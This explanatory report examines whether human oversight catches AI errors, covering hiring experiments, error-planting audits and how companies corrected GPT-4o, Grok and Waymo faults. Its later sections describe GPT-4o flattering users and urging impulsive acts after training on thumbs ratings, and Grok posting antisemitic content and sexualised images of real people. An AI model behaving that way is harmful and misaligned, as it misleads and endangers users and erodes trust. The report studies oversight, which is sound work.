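Human oversight can reduce harm only if people can tell a system's wrong outputs from its right ones. Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Canada's directive are both based on the assumption that a trained person with enough authority can do this. Researchers have tested this assumption in hiring and lending, and the results have been mostly discouraging.

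### Experiments in hiring and lending

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 other people to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict how each applicant would perform. They used a fair model that ignored gender and nationality, and a discriminatory one that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

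Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned more if the chosen applicants did well. One group had no AI, one saw the fair model's grades and one saw the discriminatory model's grades. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned the group with the discriminatory model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Even when a model clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report no automation bias.

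But this reluctance did not protect applicants. Professionals who used the discriminatory model were less likely to choose Italians. Without AI, professionals tended to favour women, but with the discriminatory model they favoured men. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the longer report on the experiment, shows this reversal mainly among male professionals. The fair model removed the gender bias, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans.

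The professionals had a reason to follow the discriminatory model, because it was the more accurate of the two. Bankers who always took its advice would have received about 120 points back on a loan of 100, compared with the 110 they actually received. The 120 figure is probably too high, because the researchers did not test the model on a separate set of applicants. People who reject advice almost at random lose most of its benefit and do not filter out its faults.

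In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington found that people followed the system much more closely. The researchers gave 528 online participants five CVs at a time and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. One candidate was unqualified. The other four were equally qualified: two white men and two men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control how biased they were.

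For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time. That share rose to 75% when the system moderately favoured white candidates and to 90% when it recommended only white candidates. When the bias was reversed, the share fell to 25% and 9% respectively. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted towards them.

A participant looking at one set of CVs had little chance of noticing moderate bias, because recommending two white men out of four equally good candidates is not an error in itself. Reviewing cases one by one is therefore a weak defence against discrimination, even when the reviewer is conscientious.

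Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one group mostly ignored the system and the other copied it. The Washington participants were not professional recruiters, received a flat fee and lost nothing by agreeing with the system, because the candidates were equally good. But neither group reliably filtered out the bias. An assessor therefore learns little from how often people follow a system, and needs to know whether they follow it less when it is wrong.

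Both experiments were also artificial. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. One exception is a study of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, recruiters have first seen a list of AI-recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared the results for 58,765 vacancies. They divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

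| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

This is the most encouraging of the three studies, because people working with the AI contacted a more balanced group than either did alone. Reviewing the AI's list was not enough by itself. The AI's top recommendations for the same vacancies had a ratio of 0.710, and the reviewers closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. The best result came from the recruiters' own searches afterwards, when they were no longer limited to the AI's suggestions.

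Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the list improved the later searches. But recruiters chose when to use it, often based on the industry or how hard the vacancy looked, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, not among people qualified for each job, and it doesn't show whether the recruiters found good candidates.

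### Does adding a person make decisions more accurate?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reviews 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever of the two was better alone.

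The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments found both patterns. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to identify birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

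Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching and reading, and found much the same. Across 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination trailed whichever was better, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks on their work were small, but the agreement with the earlier review makes the main result more credible.

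This is a problem for laws that rely on human oversight, because AI systems keep improving. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), an analysis of seven clinical case studies, describes a "dominance trap", in which a system is so much better than its users that they stop correcting it. It also found that people can still help, even with some automation bias, if they and the system tend to make different mistakes. A benefits official who is less accurate than the system on average may still catch an error that it can't, for instance by telephoning a claimant whose employer reported the wrong wages.

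Average accuracy is also a stricter test than oversight has to pass. Gaube and colleagues list three increasingly demanding things an overseer might achieve: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and producing better results with the system than either would alone. The reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues test the third. A hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy from doctors who stop the few doses that would kill someone. But it would need evidence that they do stop those doses, which average accuracy doesn't provide.

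### Can an oversight rule make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that ineffective oversight is worse than useless. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

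Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways. They frequently override recommendations to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

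The second objection, which follows from the first, is that treating a human decision-maker as the legal safeguard creates what Green calls a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a system that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed risk scores in sentencing on the ground that judges would use their discretion. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the output.

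Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The justification would include evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would publish the justification and could not start using the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. If a system violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it even with oversight. Green doesn't propose to remove people and leave the decisions to algorithms.

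The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but evidence gathered before launch can go out of date. For example, a justification based on HMRC's pilot would have described a payroll check that was missing from the rollout. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a later legal analysis, therefore argues for continuously and rigorously assessing how effective human control is.

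Public approval could also delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist. Green's evidence also includes a positive case, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk. It is more useful to ask what distinguishes such staff from the officers in London.

### Training, interfaces, authority and responsibility

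Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from asking unprepared people to do an ill-defined job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which includes not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. Each condition suggests a remedy, although the evidence for some is thin.

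Training is the most common measure. In the Washington experiment, some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they chose candidates. The University of Washington press release *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% in this group. In the underlying paper, the drop is only a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant. Training people to check outputs may be more promising. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) links the gains from working with AI to actively checking for errors and relying on the system only as much as is warranted.

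Better interfaces could help people use limited time well. Faas and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to concentrate on borderline grades. The study didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors, so an employer who adopts one still has to test it. It is also unclear whether explanations from the AI help. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but could not show that the explanations were the cause.

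Overseers need the authority to override the system, but Green observes that officials in most high-stakes settings already have it and often use it badly. Overseers can also have this authority formally but not feel free to use it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

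The last reply is that a responsible person has value even if accuracy doesn't rise. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, identifies two such benefits in the academic literature. A person can answer for a decision in a way that a machine can't, and can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. For example, a claimant who has just lost a child may need an official to extend a deadline, even though the system applied the rules correctly.

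These are good reasons to involve a person, but they are different from catching errors, and an agency shouldn't use one to excuse a failure in the other. They also depend on what the person can do. An official who signs 400 decisions a day without time to read them bears the blame but has little control. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), counts accountability among the results that effective oversight should improve, but it requires the effect to be tangible rather than symbolic. An assessor can check this by asking whether a claimant can find out who is responsible, reach that person and get the case reopened.

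### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers some outputs that the assessor knows to be wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out steps that a welfare office could adapt:

1. An experienced official works out the right amount of aid for a family without seeing the system's proposal, and a colleague verifies the answer.
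2. The assessor changes one thing in an otherwise correct proposal, such as counting wages from a job that has ended.
3. Some reviewers receive the case in their normal queue, while others receive it with a warning to look for errors.
4. The assessor records what each reviewer decided, what evidence the reviewer opened and how long the review took.

Comparing the two groups helps to explain a poor result. If reviewers catch 50 of 60 errors with a warning but only 25 of 60 without one, they evidently know how to find most of the errors. Another course on the benefit rules would probably achieve little, but more time or fewer cases might help. If they catch only 25 even after a warning, they may lack the knowledge or the records to do better.

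A second comparison shows where the review fails. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers planted hidden defects in software that people were building with AI. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Testing it with cancelled charges, though sensible, would not have revealed the fault. Other participants had evidence of the fault in front of them and still missed it. In a welfare office, a reviewer may likewise never open the pay record, open it and overlook the date, or notice the date and let the proposal through anyway. The last failure suggests a problem with the workplace rather than with the reviewer's attention.

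Planted errors work best when reviewers don't know which cases contain them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a precedent in medicine, where clinical laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. A welfare office could address AESIA's concern about deliberate errors in live use by planting them in the files of invented families and blocking any payment to those families. The test will stop working for reviewers who learn to recognise the invented files.

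How many errors are enough? Suppose the assessor plants 60 and the reviewers catch all of them. This doesn't show that they never miss one. If their true miss rate were 5%, they would catch any single error with a probability of 95%, and all 60 with a probability of

*0.95 × 0.95 × … (60 times) = 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046*

or a little under 5%. A miss rate much above 5% would make a perfect score very unlikely, so statisticians call 5% the 95% upper bound. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of planted errors, provided the reviewers caught them all. To bring the bound down to 1%, the assessor would need about 300. If reviewers miss 6 of the 60, their measured miss rate is 10% but the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

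Such tests take time. Real errors make up about 2% of the queue at the hypothetical agency from earlier sections. If planted errors are to be equally common, a test with 60 of them needs 3,000 cases, or seven and a half days' work for someone who reviews 400 a day. The assessor could save time by planting errors more often, but reviewers who see an error in one of every five cases will probably look harder than usual.

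The bound also applies only to errors like the ones in the test. An assessor who plants 60 absurdly large payments won't learn whether reviewers notice less obvious errors. The set should include subtle errors, payments that are too low as well as too high, and the faults that would do the most harm. It should also include correct proposals, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 60 errors without being able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

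Fairness is harder to test, because people may disagree about the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a reviewer must follow the provider's idea of fair hiring or may apply a different one. It concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. Planted errors would give such an expert evidence where the facts are clear, such as the date on which a job ended. For discrimination, an assessor can use the method of the hiring experiments, giving different reviewers the same file with only the name or nationality changed. A consistent difference in how reviewers treat the two versions would reveal a problem, even if no single decision was wrong.

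### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

How often staff overrule a system does not by itself show whether oversight works, though many organisations already record it. The table shows four hypothetical offices. In each, the system makes 2,000 decisions and staff overrule 20, an override rate of 1%.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors that staff fix | Correct outputs that staff spoil | Catch rate | Wrong decisions left |
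|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0 | 50% | 20 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 0 | 10% | 180 |
| D | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 60 |

Office A has a good system and excellent reviewers, while office C has a bad system and reviewers who let nearly everything through. In office D, the staff make the results worse. A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals overrode even strong recommendations nearly half the time and did no better than colleagues who had no AI.

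Someone independent has to examine a random sample of the outputs that staff approved, and another of those they overruled, to tell the offices apart. Of 100 approved decisions from office C, about nine would be wrong, compared with about one from office B and none from office A. Office D's problem would show up in the overruled decisions. Organisations seldom have a reason to recheck approved decisions, but all the errors that reviewers missed are among them.

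A log can also provide a rough catch rate without planted errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review or after release, and how serious it was. If a welfare office found 30 errors during review and 10 later through complaints, its reviewers caught at most 75%, and probably fewer, since some errors never come to light. The harder it is for affected people to complain, the higher the estimate will be, so a high figure from a place where complaining is hard deserves suspicion.

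Changes in the override rate over time are easier to interpret than a single rate. If the rate falls from 4% to 1% just after a new version of the system arrives, the system may have improved. If it falls while caseloads double, tired reviewers are a more likely explanation. The assessor should check a sample of decisions in either case.

### Time per case

Time is the easiest thing to measure and can answer some questions immediately. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each case, without breaks. If a careful official needs three minutes just to read a file, a reviewer can read at most 160 files that day. The other 240 decisions would go out with their files unread, even if the oversight policy requires a review of every case.

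To use this test, the assessor first has to find out how long a proper review takes, by timing competent people who know they can take as long as they need. 72 seconds may be plenty if the reviewer only has to compare two figures on one screen, but it would not be enough to decide whether a self-employed claimant has reported the right income.

The average review time can mislead. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each of 360 cases and ten and a half minutes on each of the other 40 also averages 72 seconds. This could be sensible if something reliably picks out the 40 difficult cases. If the reviewer ran out of patience after the first 40, most claimants got no real review. The assessor should therefore look at the whole spread of times, including those from the last hour of the shift and the busiest days of the month.

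An assessor can rule out effective oversight if review times are too short, but longer times don't prove that reviewers used them well, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

### Can overseers disagree without penalty?

A reviewer may notice an error and still approve the output because disagreeing is harder than agreeing. Sometimes the software makes it harder. If approval takes one click and an override requires a ten-minute form, each override takes as long as eight ordinary cases at 72 seconds each. A reviewer with a daily target has a strong reason to agree with the system. Asking for a reason is still worthwhile because the people who correct the system need it, but a short form would be enough. The office could also ask for brief reasons for a random sample of approvals.

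Overruling the system can have social consequences too. The assessor can find out whether managers questioned the reviewers who overruled it most often, gave them lower ratings or moved them to other work. The assessor can also ask who takes the blame after a mistake. If an official has to answer for a wrong override but nobody has to answer for a wrong approval, agreeing with the system is the safe choice even when the official has doubts.

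The assessor can reveal this pressure by planting equal numbers of overpayments and underpayments that are equally easy to spot. If reviewers correct 80% of the overpayments and 40% of the underpayments, they can evidently find errors, but they correct them more often when this saves the office money. Interviews might not uncover the difference, because people don't always know how they decide. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, how much professionals said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it.

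### What documents can and cannot establish

Most assessments begin with written questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) lists guiding questions for companies that build hiring systems on another company's AI model. Punzi and colleagues wrote the list with developers and compliance staff at a bank, and it covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, including human oversight. The questions are meant to get developers to consider whether their design is adequate and to help them collect evidence of compliance. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of the list to future work.

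Questions like these are useful early on, while the design is still easy to change. The answers can show that nobody is responsible for oversight, that the software doesn't let users reject a recommendation, or that the instructions omit a known weakness. But even a complete set of answers only describes the oversight a company intends to have. To find out what oversight it actually has, an assessor needs to pair each question with something to observe.

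| Question | What a document can show | What to observe or test |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the system, and are they competent? | Names, job descriptions and training records | Those people's results on planted errors |
| Can they reject an output? | Written authority and a button | A demonstration, and what followed past overrides |
| Do they have enough time? | The planned caseload | Recorded times, including on the busiest days |
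| Can they see what they need? | Screenshots and instructions | Whether the evidence on screen would reveal a planted error |
| Does oversight protect every group? | A policy against discrimination | Catch rates by group, and files that differ only in name or nationality |

In the Dutch childcare benefits system, reviewers could not see why the model had selected a case. An assessor who asked the fourth question would have found this fault. The first question might have produced reassuring answers, since trained civil servants did examine the files.

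An assessor can also learn something when a question goes unanswered. Punzi and colleagues warn that a company building on another firm's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show compliance, and that the employer using the finished system may then struggle to oversee it. But the employer can still test its reviewers by planting an error in a case with a known answer, which requires no access to the model.

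## How quickly can a company correct an AI system it runs itself?

A company that both develops and runs an AI system can change it without waiting for another firm. OpenAI serves ChatGPT from computers it controls, xAI runs the chatbot Grok on its own social network, X, and Waymo owns its driverless taxis. After deciding to act, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions the same night and restored an earlier model in about a day. Waymo updated about 3,000 cars in 18 days. But a company first has to notice a fault, find its cause and decide to act, and these steps can take longer than the repair.

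### From a complaint to a repair

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his prescribed medicine, and it congratulates him. His sister sees the answer and complains. Before the company can correct the chatbot, it has to receive her complaint in a form it can use. If she clicks a thumbs-down button, the company learns that someone disliked the answer but not why. If she complains on social media, the engineers may never see it.

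Someone then has to pick her complaint out from the rest. Thousands of people may have complained that day about slow replies or an irritating tone, and it is easy to file a report of a dangerous answer with reports of unhelpful ones.

Next, engineers try to reproduce the fault. This can be slow because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and its answer may depend on earlier messages or on what it has stored about the user. If the fault appears in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An engineer needs about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A report that includes the whole conversation, the time and the version of the system saves much of this work.

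The company then has to find out what caused the faulty answer. The cause could be the model's training, its stored memories of the user, the ordinary software around it, or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the company gives the model before each conversation. The company needs to know the cause to repair the fault properly, but it can limit the harm before then by restoring an earlier version.

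The company then chooses a fix, tests it and releases it, often to a few users first. After the release, the man is still not taking his medicine. To help him, the company would have to search its records for similar conversations and warn the people in them. Companies can easily skip this last stage, because few new complaints arrive once the fault has stopped.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts a process from cybersecurity to incidents with AI systems. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, before anyone complains, the company decides who may restrict the system, what should trigger a restriction and what customers will use in the meantime. Otherwise, staff have to make these decisions while the fault continues. For faults that spread very fast, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic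 restrictions.

### Fast fixes and thorough fixes

The paper also lists ways to correct an AI model that its developer still controls. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some of its abilities, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. The table also includes changed instructions, rollback and retraining. Its times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

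| Fix | Time after the decision | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | The model may follow them unevenly or change its behaviour on other topics |
| Restricted access | Minutes to hours | Some innocent users lose a feature, and the fault remains for whoever keeps it |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Everyone loses the service, including people who depend on it |
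| Rollback | Hours to days | Improvements disappear and old faults return |
| Filters | Hours to weeks | They block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones |
| Retraining or new software | Days to months | It may bring new faults |

Withdrawing the system is among the fastest fixes but causes the most disruption, while changing its instructions usually causes the least. A company can also use a quick fix to reduce the harm while it prepares a thorough one.

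The 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a dangerous virus. Companies have since used several of the tools it describes against more ordinary faults. xAI has disabled Grok's public account, limited image tools to paying subscribers and blocked some images by country. OpenAI has relied on changing a model's instructions and rolling back to an earlier version. The paper's toolkit has no separate entry for either of OpenAI's methods, although the paper does discuss going back to an earlier model. Both methods are easier for a company to choose because people can keep using the service.

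Shutting down a model has become a harder choice for companies as more people rely on AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either model at the time. They worry that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model that many customers had built into their own products, especially if those customers might switch to a competitor.

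### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It then monitored use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The update was in use for about five days, but OpenAI had limited its effects after about three.

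That is fast, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Even if ChatGPT rarely gave bad advice, many people could have received it over a weekend.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update on standard sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and on questions about the model's personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users, whereas here the person at risk was often the user. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version so that the company can compare it with the old one. Those users seemed to like the update.

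The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". For this fault, the quickest correction would have been to delay the release and find out what was bothering the testers.

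### How user ratings helped cause the fault

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

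Training an AI system on user ratings can make it flatter users even when everyone rates honestly. If 1,000 people ask whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, an encouraging answer might get 60 thumbs up and 5 down, and a cautious one 40 up and 15 down. Training on these ratings would favour encouragement. If half the restaurants fail a year later, hardly anyone will go back to change their rating. OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

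The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal this problem because they also relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to cause the fault. Their other evidence was users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. A better check would use evidence with a different weakness. For example, doctors or financial advisers could judge a random sample of the answers. Ratings are still useful for finding answers that people dislike, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

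OpenAI also learned that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier, a use it had not focused on. Flattery can seriously harm someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, though it matters little to someone who wants help with a birthday poem. OpenAI said it would make personal advice a more important part of its safety work. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over concerns about behaviour, even when A/B test results were good.

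### Two faults in Grok

xAI's Grok had two very different delays. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update brought back a set of outdated instructions for how Grok should interpret posts on X, according to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok began to echo what users had posted, including extremist views. It praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes, as Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported.

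xAI noticed the posts the next morning. The faulty code was live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. The company then disabled Grok's public account, although people could still use the chatbot privately. This was a sensible restriction because it stopped the posts that everyone could see without taking the service away from every user. In its apology, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces, xAI thanked the X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem. It traced the fault to software around the model, so it did not have to retrain the model.

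Most of this delay was probably technical or practical. The update went out late at night, and the company didn't notice anything for the first few hours. A company could shorten such a delay by releasing updates when staff are there to watch them, or by having software pause an account that suddenly posts unusual amounts of hateful text.

The second fault lasted much longer. In late December 2025, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, and some showed children. X first responded officially on 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of public criticism. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X blamed the users who had asked for the images, warned that it could suspend their accounts, and announced no change to Grok.

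In the following week, X limited image generation and editing. On 14 January it announced it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. The block also applied to paying subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. By then, about two and a half weeks had passed since the criticism began, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

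Part of this delay may have been technical. A filter has to distinguish a request to undress a stranger from a request to brighten someone's own beach photograph, and users will reword their requests to get past it. The block announced on 14 January did not work perfectly at first. The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that people could still make the images, and TechSpot mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass.

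But xAI could have reduced the harm without a perfect filter by switching off the editing of pictures of people while it built one. In July, it had disabled Grok's public account within a day. X's first response suggests that the main delay was in deciding to act. The company treated the images as misconduct by users, so it chose to punish them and leave the tool unchanged. Suspending an account may stop one person, but anyone else can make the same request until the company changes the system.

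### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and to stay stopped until it finishes. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

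Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive past to clear the way. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from combining features that each had a sensible purpose.

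The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo's monitoring detected this event, but the company recognised only later that it was part of a pattern. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release. After testing, Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

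The decision therefore came 38 days after the first known case. The release began 6 days later and took another 12 days to finish. The table compares these times with those for the other faults.

| Fault | When it began | When the company first limited it | What probably took longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Recognising the problem after release |
| Grok's offensive posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. | 8 July, about 3 p.m. | Noticing the posts and disabling the account |
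| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Second week of January 2026 | Deciding to change the system |
| Waymo's driving near school buses | Mid-September 2025 | 5 to 17 November | Recognising the pattern and finding the cause |

### When is more testing worth the delay?

Three of these four faults appeared with an update. A repair is also an update, and a rushed one can introduce another fault, so there is good reason to test repairs and release them in stages. A new mistake then affects only part of the fleet or a small share of users, but the old fault continues everywhere else. If Waymo's repair reached its cars at an even pace, the 12-day release exposed the public to as much of the old fault as leaving the entire fleet unrepaired for about 6 days.

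Suppose the hypothetical agency from earlier sections, whose staff miss 20 errors a day, must decide whether to test a repair before releasing it. There is a 10% chance that the repair contains a new fault that would cause 400 errors before anyone stopped it, so releasing it immediately would cause 40 new errors on average. If a day of testing would find half of such faults, it would prevent 20 errors on average, but 20 people would suffer from the old fault in the meantime. The first day of testing would therefore prevent as many errors as it allowed. A second day would probably find fewer faults, while another 20 people suffered from the old one.

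Rolling back to an earlier version needs less testing than a new repair because the company already knows how that version behaves in use. A company can also reduce the harm the system does during testing by restricting its use. If the agency's staff decided the affected cases by hand for a day or two, claimants might wait longer, but the system would make no further errors in those cases.

### The request to stop at school times

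In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin Independent School District demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's lawyers had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Four days after the letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at these times, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it planned a recall.

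Waymo refused to stop. The district said the company disagreed with its assessment of the risk (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). In Waymo's favor, none of the incidents had caused a collision, and the company said its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers. If it stopped, some passengers would travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses.

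But a low overall crash rate does not show that the cars were safe around school buses, where a single mistake could kill a child. The restriction would also have been temporary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety researcher Phil Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead of fully suspending service. He also asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving when it has proof that its cars are breaking traffic law. Waymo could have set such criteria before the first complaint, for example by agreeing to keep its cars away from bus routes at school times after a set number of violations.

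Waymo did restrict its service for a different fault in 2026. While still developing the final repair, it updated its cars' maps and tightened the weather limits on where and when they could drive. All affected cars had this interim remedy by 20 April, according to a recall notice from NHTSA.

### Did Waymo's fix work?

The district pointed out in its letter that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. That assurance was premature, because Waymo did not finish installing the repair until 17 November. All 19 violations took place by 14 November, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reported. The five cars may therefore still have had the old software, so their violations don't show whether the repair worked.

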